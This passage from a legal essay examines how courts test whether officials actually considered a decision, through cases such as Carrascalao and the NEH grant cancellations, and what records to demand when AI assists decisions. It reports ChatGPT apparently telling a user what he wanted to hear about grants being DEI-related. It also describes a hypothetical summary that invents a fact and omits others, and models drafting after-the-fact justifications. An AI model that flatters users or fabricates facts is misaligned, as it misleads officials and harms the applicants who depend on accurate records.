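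In *WAEE* (2003), the Federal Court cautioned that judges should be slower to draw this inference if the reasons are otherwise thorough and mention the issue somewhere. Silence is also weaker evidence when no statute requires reasons. In *Lonrho* (1989), the House of Lords said that a minister's failure to give reasons suggests that he had no good ones only if all the other known facts point overwhelmingly to a different decision.

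### Forty-three minutes

In *Carrascalao*, the judges set aside the decisions of Australia's immigration minister because of how little time he had spent on them, although his written reasons were thorough and covered everything they should. The minister had cancelled the visas of two men with links to motorcycle gangs. Mr Taulahi had come from Tonga aged 12 and ran an earthmoving business with about 20 employees. Mr Carrascalao had come from East Timor aged seven and had lived in Australia for 41 years. At 4:15 pm on 14 December 2016, the Federal Court set both cancellations aside and ordered the government to release the men immediately.

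The government had expected to lose. The day before, an official had told staff at the prison holding Mr Taulahi that the department would probably cancel his visa again and re-detain him. The department now finished its papers for the minister and emailed his office about 370 pages on Mr Carrascalao at 7:37 pm and about 330 pages on Mr Taulahi at 7:43 pm. The minister cancelled Mr Taulahi's visa at 8:18 pm and Mr Carrascalao's at 8:25 pm, before either man had left detention.

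After allowing five minutes for printing the first file, the judges found that the minister had at most 43 minutes to consider both cases. He had not seen drafts of the papers, because the department had told its staff not to show him any. He had signed statements that he had given "full consideration" to all the information in each case. The judges held that he had not had time for the active intellectual process that the law required. They said he might honestly have believed the statements, but that his belief did not settle whether he had considered the cases as the law required.

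The judges accepted the minister's two defences in principle: he could rely on his department's summaries, and he already knew both cases because he had cancelled the same visas that April and May. But in its paper on each man, the department had told him to decide after considering all of the material, so he could not treat the summary as a substitute. He had made his earlier decisions seven or eight months before, relying on secret information that he did not use this time, and he offered no evidence of how much he remembered.

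Neither the minister nor his chief of staff gave evidence. Under the Australian case *Jones v Dunkel* (1959), a court can draw an inference with more confidence if the person who could contradict it does not testify. The Federal Court had used this rule against another minister in 1996. That minister had at most a few days for documents that would take some days to read, and his adviser testified that he normally read everything. The trial judge adjourned the hearing so that the minister could say whether he had read these documents, but he never said.

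The Federal Court of Australia limited the inference. Mr Carrascalao also argued that the minister had ignored a submission from his solicitor, but he lost on that point because the submission was short. A minister without time to read 370 pages may still have read the few most important ones.

Few applicants could have assembled such a detailed timeline. The government produced some of the evidence only because the court's chief justice had ordered it to explain why it had not released the men.

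### Eleven minutes or sixty-nine

The court faced a harder question about timing in *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019), decided by Murphy, Rangiah and O'Callaghan. Frederick Chetcuti had come from Malta in 1948, aged two, and had served 24 years in prison for murdering his wife. The minister cancelled his visa in March 2017, then agreed that the Federal Court should quash the decision and planned to make a new one. At 9:16 am on 14 August, an official reported that about 130 pages were on the minister's desk. The minister's office heard at 10:14 am that the court had quashed the old decision, and he signed the new one 11 minutes later, at 10:25 am.

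The decision-maker had 69 minutes if he started reading when the papers reached his desk, but 11 if he started when the news arrived, which his lawyers accepted was too short. No one who knew when he started gave evidence.

The documents conflicted on when the decision-maker was meant to consider the department's paper. Its heading asked him to consider it after the court case had ended, and the 10:14 email said he was "now able to consider the submission". But an entry in the office's document system said the papers were for him to consider while he waited for news that the case had ended. He also knew what the court would do, so it would have made sense to start early.

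Justices Murphy and Rangiah found that the minister had probably started after 10:14, partly because of a mistake on the page he signed. It stated that he had considered all the information provided "by, or on behalf of" Mr Chetcuti, but there was none, because nobody had told Mr Chetcuti that the minister was about to decide. They thought a minister who had spent an hour on the file would have noticed the mistake. They also drew an inference from the government's failure to call the official who handled the papers in the minister's office. They did not need to decide whether to hold the minister's own failure to testify against him, since ministers often have good reasons not to testify.

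Two judges quashed the decision. Justice O'Callaghan dissented because he thought the words were standard wording that someone had failed to delete, and did not show how long the minister had spent reading.

A rough calculation gives the dissent some support. Suppose that the two starting times seemed equally likely at first, and that nine in ten ministers with 11 minutes would miss the stray words, compared with six in ten with an hour. The mistake then raises the probability of the late start from 50% to 60%. That is enough to win on the balance of probabilities, and the other evidence may have added to it, but it is hardly the "clear evidence" that *Carrascalao* required.

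### The limits of the arithmetic

The trial judge in *Chetcuti* had to read one 46-page attachment himself, which took him over 20 minutes, or at least 26 seconds a page. The table applies that pace to both cases.

| What the minister might have had to read | Pages | Time at the judge's pace | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both full files in *Carrascalao* | About 700 | About 5 hours | 43 minutes |
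| The department's papers and the draft reasons in *Carrascalao* | 41 | About 18 minutes | 43 minutes |
| The full file in *Chetcuti* | About 130 | About 56 minutes | 11 or 69 minutes |

The minister in *Carrascalao* could not have read both files, but he could have read the department's papers and the draft reasons with 25 minutes to spare. The result therefore depended on what the law required him to read. If the department had written better summaries and had not told him to consider everything, 43 minutes might have been enough. This matters for AI because a program can summarize 700 pages in ten. A court would then need to know whether the summary was fair before it could say how much time the official needed.

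A timeline can show that an official had too little time to consider a decision, but it cannot show that an official with enough time used it to think. If the minister had left the papers on his desk until ten that night before signing them, calculating the time available would not have helped either man.

The calculation also needs a starting time. In both cases a court order forced the minister to act within hours, and officials reported every step by email. Most decisions have no such record, and an average doesn't show how long any one decision took. Suppose an officer under the invented Street Stalls Act decides 120 applications in a four-hour afternoon, an average of two minutes each. The officer may have spent one minute on each of 100 easy cases and seven minutes on each of 20 hard ones, including the baker's.

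Case-management software often records when an officer opens a file and when the officer decides it, which would answer the question that divided the judges in *Chetcuti*. These records show only the longest time the officer could have spent on the file, because it can be open while the officer is doing something else.

### The census question

Documents can also show that an official gave a false reason. In March 2018 the US Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask whether people were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. States and civil rights groups sued, fearing that many households with immigrants would not reply.

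The record the government first gave the court fitted that account. Ross then added a memo admitting he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers pressed for more, and the government agreed to add over 12,000 pages. In a May 2017 email, Ross complained that nobody had acted on his "months old request" for a citizenship question. His policy director replied that they would have to get the Justice Department to ask for it. Commerce officials also approached the Department of Homeland Security and the office that runs the immigration courts, but neither would make the request. The Justice Department's civil rights staff became interested only after Ross spoke to the Attorney General.

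In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a new Secretary may arrive with a policy in mind and look for support from other agencies. He also thought the evidence would have justified adding the question. But Ross's only stated reason was to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which seemed to have played no part in his decision, and Roberts wrote that this reason "seems to have been contrived". The Court sent the matter back to the Commerce Department, and the government soon dropped the question.

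The challengers proved this without questioning Ross, because the Supreme Court had blocked his testimony but let them question other officials. Roberts thought the trial judge had ordered the other officials' questioning too early, but that documents which emerged later had justified it. This is awkward for future challengers, who may need the hidden documents to show that they are entitled to look for them.

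Justice Thomas, joined by two colleagues, objected that the court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted that an otherwise adequate reason was sincere. He feared that opponents of any policy would now search for emails suggesting another motive. The danger is real, because officials often have several reasons and write down the most respectable one. But the ruling is narrower than he suggested, because it allows officials to have unstated reasons as long as the stated one was also a reason.

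A prompt could provide the same kind of evidence as Ross's emails. An officer who types "Find me a safety reason to refuse this baker" has decided for some other reason and is looking for a pretext. The refusal might still be worded exactly like one that an officer honestly based on the accident reports.

### The humanities grants

In early April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. In letters to recipients, the government said that their grants no longer served the agency's priorities and that the NEH was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. The letters did not mention AI. Writers, scholars and three academic associations sued in New York.

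The government gave the court 27 documents as the administrative record. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon explains that none of them showed how anyone had chosen the grants, who had applied the criteria or what they had read. All the documents came from the NEH, although staff from DOGE, the cost-cutting office, had worked on the cancellations. On 18 December 2025 she ruled that the record was incomplete. Four days later, in her order in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2025), she called it "far from complete" and found that the government had not searched its files in good faith. *The Authors Guild v. NEH* (2026), a later opinion from the Southern District of New York, records that she gave the government until mid-January to search properly and until the end of January to make four officials available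 for questioning.

The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which showed that NEH staff had begun by rating Biden-era grants by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding such work. Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over in March 2025. Neither had worked in government or judged humanities projects before. Fox searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into lists headed "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

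Fox used ChatGPT to check the grants that NEH staff had marked as unrelated to these subjects. He pasted in the short description of each project from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had not read the grant applications.

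ChatGPT answered yes for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, apparently because they could help explain Jewish thought. It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied American cities, though its explanation named no connection to diversity. Judge McMahon suggested that it may have guessed that Fox wanted reasons for cancelling grants, and supplied them. The wording of the question is a simpler explanation for many of the answers. Most humanities projects concern some people's history, culture or beliefs, so a question containing "at all" invites a yes. That does not explain the answer about plastics, which was wrong.

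The acting chairman of the NEH, Michael McDonald, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. When lawyers later showed him some of its explanations, he agreed that they did not make sense. In one, ChatGPT had connected a project to digitise old books with movable flaps to inclusivity. On 1 April he had asked Fox to spare projects whose explanations in the spreadsheet made clear that they had no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request. DOGE staff wrote and sent the cancellation letters, and McDonald testified that someone else, presumably at DOGE, had typed his name on them.

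The evidence does not quite show that ChatGPT's answers caused the grants to be cancelled. DOGE's lists contained about 1,477 grants to cancel, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. A process that cancels about 97% of the grants depends little on a yes-or-no answer about each one. The chairman testified that the aim had been to start with "a clean slate", and his email implies that DOGE was going to cancel some grants even where the explanation showed no link to DEI. For those grants, at least, the answers made no difference.

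Fox's use of ChatGPT helped the people who lost their grants. If he had skimmed the descriptions and marked each one himself, they would have had to infer his criterion from the results. Because he used ChatGPT, he had to write the criterion down in a prompt, which showed that it was very broad and had little to do with scholarly merit.

### What the judgment decided

The Authors Guild (2026), one of the plaintiffs, announced on 7 May that the court had ordered the government to reinstate every cancelled grant. Judge McMahon's judgment rested on three grounds. The government had violated the right to free speech by penalising viewpoints, and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by selecting grants according to characteristics such as race and sex. DOGE had also made the decisions without authority from Congress, which had given power over NEH grants to the NEH's chairperson.

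The judge did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious under the Administrative Procedure Act. In her 2025 preliminary ruling in the Southern District of New York, she thought the plaintiffs would probably win under that Act, but only because the cancellations seemed to violate free speech. Two emergency orders that the Supreme Court issued in 2025, about education and health research grants, make it doubtful that ordinary federal courts can hear claims under the Act over cancelled grants. Those claims may belong in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court that handles contract disputes with the government. She left the question open because the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds and would gain nothing more from this one.

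The judgment therefore does not establish that an official acts unlawfully by asking ChatGPT about an application, or by deciding on a one-paragraph description. The facts would have made a strong case under *State Farm*, because nobody considered what the projects were for, how much work their authors had done or whether they had given up teaching jobs to do it. But a future challenger will have to argue that point afresh. The government's best argument on appeal would probably be that the whole dispute belonged in the other court, which would leave her account of what happened largely untouched.

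The case is more useful as a precedent about evidence. The government presented 27 documents as the complete record, a claim courts would normally accept under the presumption of regularity. The plaintiffs overcame that presumption by showing that the documents could not explain the decision. Someone who suspects that an agency relied on software can make the same argument without knowing which program it used. If 1,400 people receive the same letter within three days and the record contains nothing about how officials chose them, the record is incomplete.

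### Prompts and logs as records

Plaintiffs can obtain prompts and answers only if somebody keeps them. Fox had put ChatGPT's answers into spreadsheets, but a chat can disappear when an employee closes an account. In *Mehrara*, the Canadian judge warned against systematically deleting what the Chinook software had generated. The Quebec judge who set aside the arbitration award had no prompts, so he or she had to infer the use of AI from the invented references.

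In August 2026 the US National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, issued its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. The guidance explains that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record, and that the material's status depends on what happens to it afterwards. A prompt is probably a record if someone saves it in an agency's system and then circulates it or uses it for official business, and an answer probably is on similar terms. If an employee asks a few preliminary questions, changes topic and never uses the answers, they are probably not records. Text that merely remains on the servers of a company such as OpenAI does not necessarily count as received by the agency.

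An agency's log of its employees' AI use becomes a record only in certain circumstances, such as when the agency extracts it for an investigation into an employee.

Fox's prompts and answers would probably have qualified, since he used them to prepare lists that he sent to the chairman. But the agency might not have had to keep them for long. The guidance allows agencies to destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, once the later one exists. An agency could argue that ChatGPT's answers were intermediary and that the final list of grants was the later record. That list would show which grants the government had cancelled, but might not show what Fox had asked.

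The guidance concerns public-records law, which governs what agencies must keep and when they may throw it away. An administrative record has a different purpose. It lets a court see what the decision-makers had in front of them. Fischer (2026) states in *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers*, which accompanied the guidance, that the guidance does not cover e-discovery, the process of handing over electronic evidence in a lawsuit. An agency that correctly classifies a chat as a non-record may therefore still have to produce it. If an officer reads a chatbot's assessment of the baker's application on a private account and refuses the licence because of it, the chat might not count as a record under the guidance, but the officer plainly considered it.

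Judge McMahon defined the court's record as everything that decision-makers "directly or indirectly considered", quoting a 2018 ruling in *Oceana v. Ross*, a dispute about how the government counts fish caught by accident. In the 2019 appeal of *Oceana*, the D.C. Circuit held that internal deliberative documents, such as drafts and staff advice, generally do not belong in the record. Officials would advise less frankly if every draft might end up in court. As a result, an agency may often leave out the documents that best show whether anyone deliberated.

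Agencies will probably argue that prompts and a model's answers are deliberative too. The argument is reasonable when an official uses a model to test the weak points of a draft, much as the official might ask a colleague. It is much weaker when the model's answers are used to sort applications. If a danger score leads an officer to refuse an application, the score and the instructions that produced it are part of the material on which the officer decided. Officials might need protection to write prompts frankly, but that reason does not extend to the model's answers.

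Once an agency expects a lawsuit, American law requires it to preserve relevant evidence, even if it would normally destroy that evidence on a schedule. If it loses electronic evidence anyway, the judge can presume that the evidence was unfavourable only after finding that the agency meant to deprive the other side of it. An agency that routinely deletes its prompts after 30 days, before anyone has threatened to sue, will usually avoid that presumption.

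## What follows a failure to consider, and whether decisions improve

Someone who proves that an official ignored a mandatory factor usually wins only an order that sets the decision aside and sends it back to the official. The official may then consider the factor properly and lawfully reach the same result, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did after losing *Chenery*. In *Getting What You Want from Admin Law*, Rock and Weeks attribute the gap between what applicants want and what courts can give them partly to the procedural nature of judicial review.

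Courts very rarely dictate the result. vLex's *Two wrongs do not always make a writ* describes an exception, the Australian case *Plaintiff S297* (2015). A cap on visa numbers had stopped a refugee from getting a protection visa. The High Court held the cap invalid and ordered the immigration minister to decide the application. He refused it, saying that giving permanent visas to people who had arrived by boat without permission was not in the national interest. The court held that the refusal was also unlawful and, because no lawful ground for refusal remained, ordered him to grant the visa.

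### Errors that make no difference

Courts uphold many flawed decisions because they conclude that the flaw did not matter. In *Peko-Wallsend*, Justice Mason left it unclear how likely it must be that an error changed the result. The High Court of Australia settled this in *LPDT v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2024), holding that the challenger must show a realistic possibility that the decision could have been different, a test the judges said is not "demanding or onerous".

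LPDT, a Vietnamese man, had lost his visa after drug convictions, and a tribunal refused to restore it. A ministerial direction required the tribunal to assess the seriousness of his offences under several headings, one of which listed crimes that Australians regard as very serious. None of his crimes was on the list, but the tribunal held that this heading counted strongly against him. It also found that he had reoffended after a written warning about his visa, although there was no evidence of one.

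The Federal Court's appeal judges accepted that these were errors but thought the tribunal would have refused him anyway. The High Court unanimously disagreed. The tribunal had weighed the seriousness of his crimes against his family ties, and judges could not work out how a correct assessment would have changed the balance without doing the weighing themselves. AUSPUBLAW's *What If* describes the test as a counterfactual, but judges may not answer it by rewriting the tribunal's reasons.

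English courts used to refuse a remedy only if the outcome would inevitably have been the same. Since 2015, section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 has required them to refuse one if the claimant was "highly likely" to have got much the same result from a lawful process, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting it. A public body can raise this argument when the claimant asks for permission to bring the case, so the claim may end before a full hearing on how the official decided.

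In the *Bradbury CA Judgment* of April 2025, the Court of Appeal left in place permissions for two farm developments that a planning committee in the Brecon Beacons had approved without the required habitat assessments. When officials finished the assessments, they recommended conditions to protect the River Wye that were materially identical to those the committee had already imposed. Lord Justice Lewis nevertheless called the "highly likely" test a high one, and said that judges should examine the error's effect on the actual decision, not predict what the public body would otherwise have done. That distinction is hard to apply, because any finding about what is "highly likely" involves some prediction. It makes most sense as a warning to rely on the official's own reasoning, not the judge's opinion of the merits.

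*Making a difference* (Green and Rowlands, 2026), a barristers' review of recent cases, shows that whether a court grants a remedy depends heavily on the evidence of whether the failure affected the outcome. The Isle of Wight council approved 473 homes without publishing its agreement on what the developer would contribute. The Court of Appeal could not tell whether public comments would have changed the sum, so it granted a remedy. Bromley council closed an adult education centre without consulting its users. But it had explained its decision fully, and the High Court was satisfied that nothing the users could have said would have changed the outcome.

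In Jeanell Hippolyte's case, the first judge refused a remedy after hearing barristers argue about how the minister would have used her discretion. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling because the minister had never considered using her discretion and had given no evidence of what she would have done. According to Jackson's *The "highly likely" test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act*, this was the first time an appeal court had reversed such a refusal. Green and Rowlands conclude that courts should be especially careful where an official did not exercise a discretion at all, rather than exercised it but overlooked a factor. An officer who merely approved a program's recommendation arguably did not exercise discretion either, so the council would struggle to show that the result would have been the same.

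American law has two rules that can conflict. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to take account of "prejudicial error", and under *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009) the challenger normally has to show that a mistake did harm. But under *Chenery*, judges may not uphold a discretionary decision on grounds the agency did not give. In *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), an appeals court found that a regulator had made legal errors when it banned a banker from the industry, but upheld the ban because the evidence supported it. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the regulator had to reconsider.

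The two rules conflicted in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration had told makers of flavoured vaping liquids that their marketing plans were critical, then rejected their applications without evaluating the plans. The government argued that the plans would have made no difference. The Supreme Court said the appeals court had read *Calcutt* too broadly and told it to reconsider the question, without deciding whether the government was right.

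American judges can also send a decision back while leaving it in force. Under *Allied-Signal* (1993), the D.C. Circuit asks how serious the flaw is and how much disruption cancelling the decision would cause. Leaving the decision in force avoids disrupting an industry that has already adapted to a rule, but it is of little use to someone opposing a mine if the company can dig in the meantime.

Suppose an officer overlooked the baker's livelihood, and there was a one in ten chance that considering it would have led to a licence.

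| Country | What saves the refusal | Likely result for the baker |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | No realistic possibility of a different result | The court sets the refusal aside |
| England | A high likelihood of much the same result | No remedy, if the council can prove the odds |
| United States | The baker cannot show harm, or only one result was lawful | Unclear, but usually a new decision if the officer had a real choice |

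In theory, English courts can uphold a flawed decision more easily than Australian courts can. In practice the difference is smaller, because judges seldom know how likely it is that the decision would have been the same without the flaw, and English courts are reluctant to predict this.

### The second decision on the Independent Living Fund

In *Bracking*, the claimants won the usual remedy, but the new minister then decided again to close the fund. The High Court's account of that second decision in *Aspinall* contains signs of both real thought and work done to satisfy a judge if the decision was challenged.

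Three officials reread all the consultation responses, from more than 2,000 people, and showed the minister some of the users' own words. His private office marked up the advice by hand. Beside a passage about the harm to users, someone wrote, "Mike, you must pay particular consideration to these elements". The staff probably expected a court to read these notes.

Other parts of the file look less rehearsed. The minister wanted to know how many users had lost part of their care after moving to council support alone, and officials had to correct his belief that some had already moved. He kept returning to the idea of ring-fencing the money even though the Treasury opposed it. He also learned that if the department kept the money and cut it by a tenth, some users could lose £80 a week, roughly one eight-hour shift from a personal assistant.

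His misunderstanding is better evidence of deliberation than the handwritten reminders, because it shows that he was forming his own view of the problem and testing it. The result was almost the same. The government closed the fund at the end of June 2015, three months later than it had planned.

### How often the second decision differs

*To the Chevron Station* (Schuck and Elliott, 1990) questioned the common assumption that a court's ruling controls what the agency does next. It traced cases that American federal appeals courts had sent back to agencies in the mid-1980s, and found that the challengers obtained major changes in the agency's position in about 40% of them. *Judicial review outcomes* (Creyke and McMillan, 2004) followed up cases that people had won against Australian federal agencies over a decade from 1984, and found that about 60% of the applicants eventually got a favourable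 decision. The two studies measured different outcomes in different kinds of dispute, so the higher Australian figure does not show that Australian agencies were more open-minded.

In England, Varda Bondy, Lucinda Platt and Maurice Sunkin started from 502 judgments that the Administrative Court gave between July 2010 and February 2012, and asked lawyers what happened afterwards. The Nuffield Foundation's *Report challenges Government criticism of judicial review*, a summary from the study's funder, says the cases produced tangible benefits for individuals and the public. Some public bodies also made changes in response to points claimants raised, even when the claimants lost.

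These studies measured results, which are only indirect evidence of deliberation. An agency may change its decision because it thought again, but it may also do so to avoid another lawsuit or because it received better evidence. If it repeats its decision, it may have ignored the court or, like the minister in *Aspinall*, considered the matter carefully and still disagreed with the claimant. The finding about claimants who lost is the most encouraging, since a public body that has just won has less need to change anything.

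### Better thinking or better files

Optimists say that judicial review makes officials think again. William Pedersen, a lawyer at the Environmental Protection Agency, wrote in 1975 that detailed review gives people in the agency who care about well-reasoned decisions "a lever with which to move those who do not". For example, an engineer who doubts a pollution estimate gets more attention if the agency's lawyers fear that the estimate could make them lose in court.

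Some statistical evidence supports this view. Platt, Sunkin and Kerman Calvo (2010) compared legal challenges to English councils with the councils' official performance ratings, the same ratings that Ealing disputed. Councils that faced more challenges tended to improve afterwards. But the ratings partly reflected how well councils managed and documented their work, so better paperwork could account for some of the improvement.

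Pessimists say that officials mainly learn to write better files. Simon Halliday's *Judicial Review and Compliance with Administrative Law* (2004) examined homelessness decisions in three English councils that had often faced court challenges. The councils still made unlawful decisions, and some officers used what they had learned about the law to write letters that would survive a challenge. In *Carrascalao*, the Australian minister cancelled two visas again within hours of losing in court, without taking the time to protect the new decisions from challenge.

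The same work often produces both effects. The officials who collected users' own words in 2013 were protecting the next decision from a lawsuit, but they also put those words in front of the minister. Compiling a good file used to require somebody to read the evidence, and reading it sometimes changed people's minds. The pessimists' complaint becomes much more serious if an agency can compile a good file without anyone reading the evidence.

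### When a second set of reasons costs almost nothing

English courts already give weight to assessments written after the decision. In autumn 2023 the British government banned XL Bully dogs but exempted existing owners who met certain conditions. According to the equality assessment, which was a few sentences long, officials knew of no evidence that people with protected characteristics were more likely to own these dogs.

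A much fuller assessment followed in May 2024. It recognised that an exempt dog had to live at its owner's address for all but 30 days a year, which could cause trouble for people who needed long medical treatment elsewhere and for women fleeing domestic abuse, but concluded that public safety justified the condition. The trial judge held that the government had breached the equality duty when it made the ban, but refused a remedy because the later assessment persuaded her that the minister would have imposed the ban anyway. The Court of Appeal upheld that refusal in *Sophie Coulthard & Anor, R (on the application of)* (2025), rejecting an argument that laws creating criminal offences deserve an exception.

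In 2008 the Court of Appeal quashed rules on physically restraining children in custody, although the government had by then produced the race equality assessment it had originally omitted. Lord Justice Buxton called the assessment an "attempt to validate the decision that had already been taken". The court was less suspicious in 2016, when it said that judges should not quash decisions merely to punish the government, and should look at the "adequacy and good faith" of the later assessment.

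FTB Chambers' *Environmental principles in the Court of Appeal* reports that the judges used this approach again in July 2025, in a dispute about energy efficiency policy for new buildings. FTB Chambers' *Court of Appeal Rules of Section 19 of the Environment Act 2021* (2025) explains that nobody had told the minister who approved the policy about the duty to have due regard to environmental principles, and that the department made up for the omission with a later assessment.

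A language model could write an adequate assessment of the dog ban within minutes, listing the groups affected and explaining in a paragraph on each why the ban was still proportionate. A department might then be tempted to skip the assessment and generate one only if somebody sued. This would undermine the rule in *Bracking* that the minister must consider equality before deciding, because a breach would still be unlawful but would have little consequence for the department.

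Courts would then have to rely mainly on whether officials acted in good faith, and the text of an assessment is poor evidence of that. The May 2024 assessment discusses an exemption for owners who needed medical care away from home and gives reasons for rejecting it, but a model could write that too. Judges would learn more from whether anyone had the authority and time to change the ban, and whether officials asked questions they did not already know the answers to.

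A model that drafts quickly can also help an honest official. In 2013 it could have sorted the 2,000 responses in an hour and picked out the ones that described something new, leaving officials more time to investigate ring-fencing. If fewer challengers won, and fewer of the winners got a different result when the decision was retaken, the department might be making better first decisions or writing better defences of bad ones, and court statistics would not show which.

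### One tool and thousands of decisions

Sending a decision back helps the person who sued, but when software has repeated a mistake across thousands of cases, most of the people affected never sue. In England they normally have to start a claim within three months, and many will not learn by then that the software left something out.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government calculated welfare debts from averaged annual income, which could not show what a person had earned in a particular fortnight. In November 2019 it conceded that one woman's debt based on averaging was invalid. A class action ended in a settlement, and in 2021 the Federal Court recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Averaging was inadequate proof for all of them, so the government could cancel debts based on it without working out what each person had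 earned.

An omitted factor is harder to correct in bulk because it matters in some cases and not in others. Suppose the council's program left livelihood out of 4,000 refusals, and considering it would have changed 200 of them. If a court knew nothing more about any individual, the English test could deny a remedy to all 4,000, including the 200, because each application would have had a 95% chance of being refused anyway. Under the Australian test, all 4,000 might be entitled to a new decision, which would take officers 2,000 hours at half an hour each.

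The council could start with the applicants who wrote about their livelihood. It would need to find them by searching the original forms, not the program's summaries. If there were 600 of them, officers could read their applications in 300 hours. Correcting the program, running all 4,000 applications again and having officers approve the results would be much quicker, but the council might end up with the same refusals, each with a new paragraph about livelihood.

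## What evidence of deliberation to require when AI assists a decision

A new paragraph about livelihood is poor evidence that an officer considered livelihood, because a program can add one to every refusal. So far courts have had to rely on whatever officials left behind, such as emails, spreadsheets and references to cases that did not exist. But a department that introduces an AI tool can decide in advance what its officers and software will record, and legislatures can require it to keep those records. The possible records vary widely in how much they would prove, and some would be very easy to fake.

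### One claim and four factors

Suppose a statute creates a benefit for people who need care at home.

> *Home Care Allowance Act, section 4.* An officer may pay an allowance to a person who needs help at home. In deciding, the officer must have regard to (a) the help the person needs, (b) the help that relatives can give, (c) the person's savings, and (d) the risk to the person if the officer refuses.

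Mr Doyle, who is 79, applies with a file of 60 pages. A language model condenses the file to one page and recommends refusal, and an officer refuses the application. According to the summary, he has "some mobility problems", lives with a daughter who looks after him, has £18,000 in savings and wears an alarm he can press if he falls. No document in the file mentions an alarm. His doctor reports two falls a month, always at night, and his daughter writes that she works four nights a week. A builder has quoted £15,000 to replace the roof.

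The table lists records that would help to show that the officer considered each factor.

| Factor | Passage the officer opened | Note the officer made at the time | Argument the officer answered | What the software left out or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help needed | The doctor's report | "Falls only at night, getting out of bed" | Two falls a month call for paid help | Left out how often he falls |
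| Relatives' help | The daughter's letter | "Alone four nights a week" | She cannot help him while she is at work | Left out her night shifts |
| Savings | The bank statement and the builder's quote | "Only £3,000 left after the roof" | He cannot spend the same money twice | Left out the quote |
| Risk after a refusal | The hospital's letter about his last fall | "Rang the daughter. He has no alarm" | Nobody would find him until morning | Added the alarm |

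The note about the phone call is the most convincing entry. The officer could not honestly have written it without doubting the summary and asking someone who knew. The note that the man is alone four nights a week is weaker, since a program could have taken it from the daughter's letter.

The officer may answer all four arguments and still refuse. Suppose he accepts that Mr Doyle falls at night while his daughter is out, but writes in the refusal that the £3,000 would pay for a night carer until a free council service starts in March. Mr Doyle may think that harsh, but he can hardly claim that the officer ignored his daughter's shifts.

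Few decisions would need all sixteen entries. Under *Plaintiff M1*, the effort required depends on what the person has said. If nobody disputes the savings, for example, the figure is enough. The records matter most where the applicant's evidence contradicts the recommendation, and a department could require notes only in those cases.

### Seven kinds of evidence

A department could also collect evidence automatically, or test its officers and its software.

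| Evidence | What it can prove | How someone could fake or avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Log of documents viewed | Whether the officer opened the daughter's letter | Click through the whole file |
| Time spent | The longest the officer could have spent reading | Leave the file open over lunch |
| Signed statement | That the officer was willing to sign | Sign without reading |
| Saved prompts and outputs | What the officer asked and what the software answered | Use a private account |
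| Override statistics | How often officers depart from recommendations | Override a few cases at random |
| Seeded errors | What share of planted faults officers notice | Warn the officers first |
| Validation study of the tool | How often summaries omit or distort a factor | Test it on easy files |

Viewing logs can disprove consideration more easily than they can prove it. If the summary omitted the night shifts and the log shows that the officer never opened the daughter's letter, then the officer did not know about the shifts unless somebody mentioned them. This evidence is almost as good as the proof in *Peko-Wallsend*. If the officer did open the letter, the log doesn't show whether they read it. The logs therefore help applicants more than departments, which is a reason to make them compulsory.

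Logs are more useful if the summary links each statement to a page, which the Home Office's pilot summaries did not do. With links, an officer could see at once that the alarm had no source. The log would also show which links the officer followed.

General signed statements have proved unreliable. The Australian minister signed that he had given full consideration to two long files when he had at most 43 minutes for both, and a Canadian officer had supposedly verified the letter about robot panels. A narrower statement would be better evidence. An officer can sincerely believe "I have considered everything", but would knowingly be lying if they signed "I have read the daughter's letter on page 31" without opening it.

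Saved prompts can reveal a criterion or a motive, as they did in the humanities grants case. In Mr Doyle's case, the most damaging prompt would be "Draft a refusal", sent before the officer had opened any of the documents.

A department can learn little from override rates alone, but it can use them to decide where to look. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises early advice from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. The ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its output. Their decisions might then count as fully automated under the law. The ICO was right to treat constant agreement as a reason to ask for better evidence.

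Planting errors in AI summaries can provide some evidence of whether officers check them. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by occasionally inserting a picture of a weapon into the image of an ordinary bag. A benefits department could mix in 50 summaries that each omit or invent something important, and count how many its officers corrected. If they corrected 40, the true catch rate for faults like these would probably be between about 67% and 89%. The department would have to use closed files or reveal each planted fault before anyone received a decision. It would also need to vary the faults, since officers may notice an invented fact more easily than a missing one.

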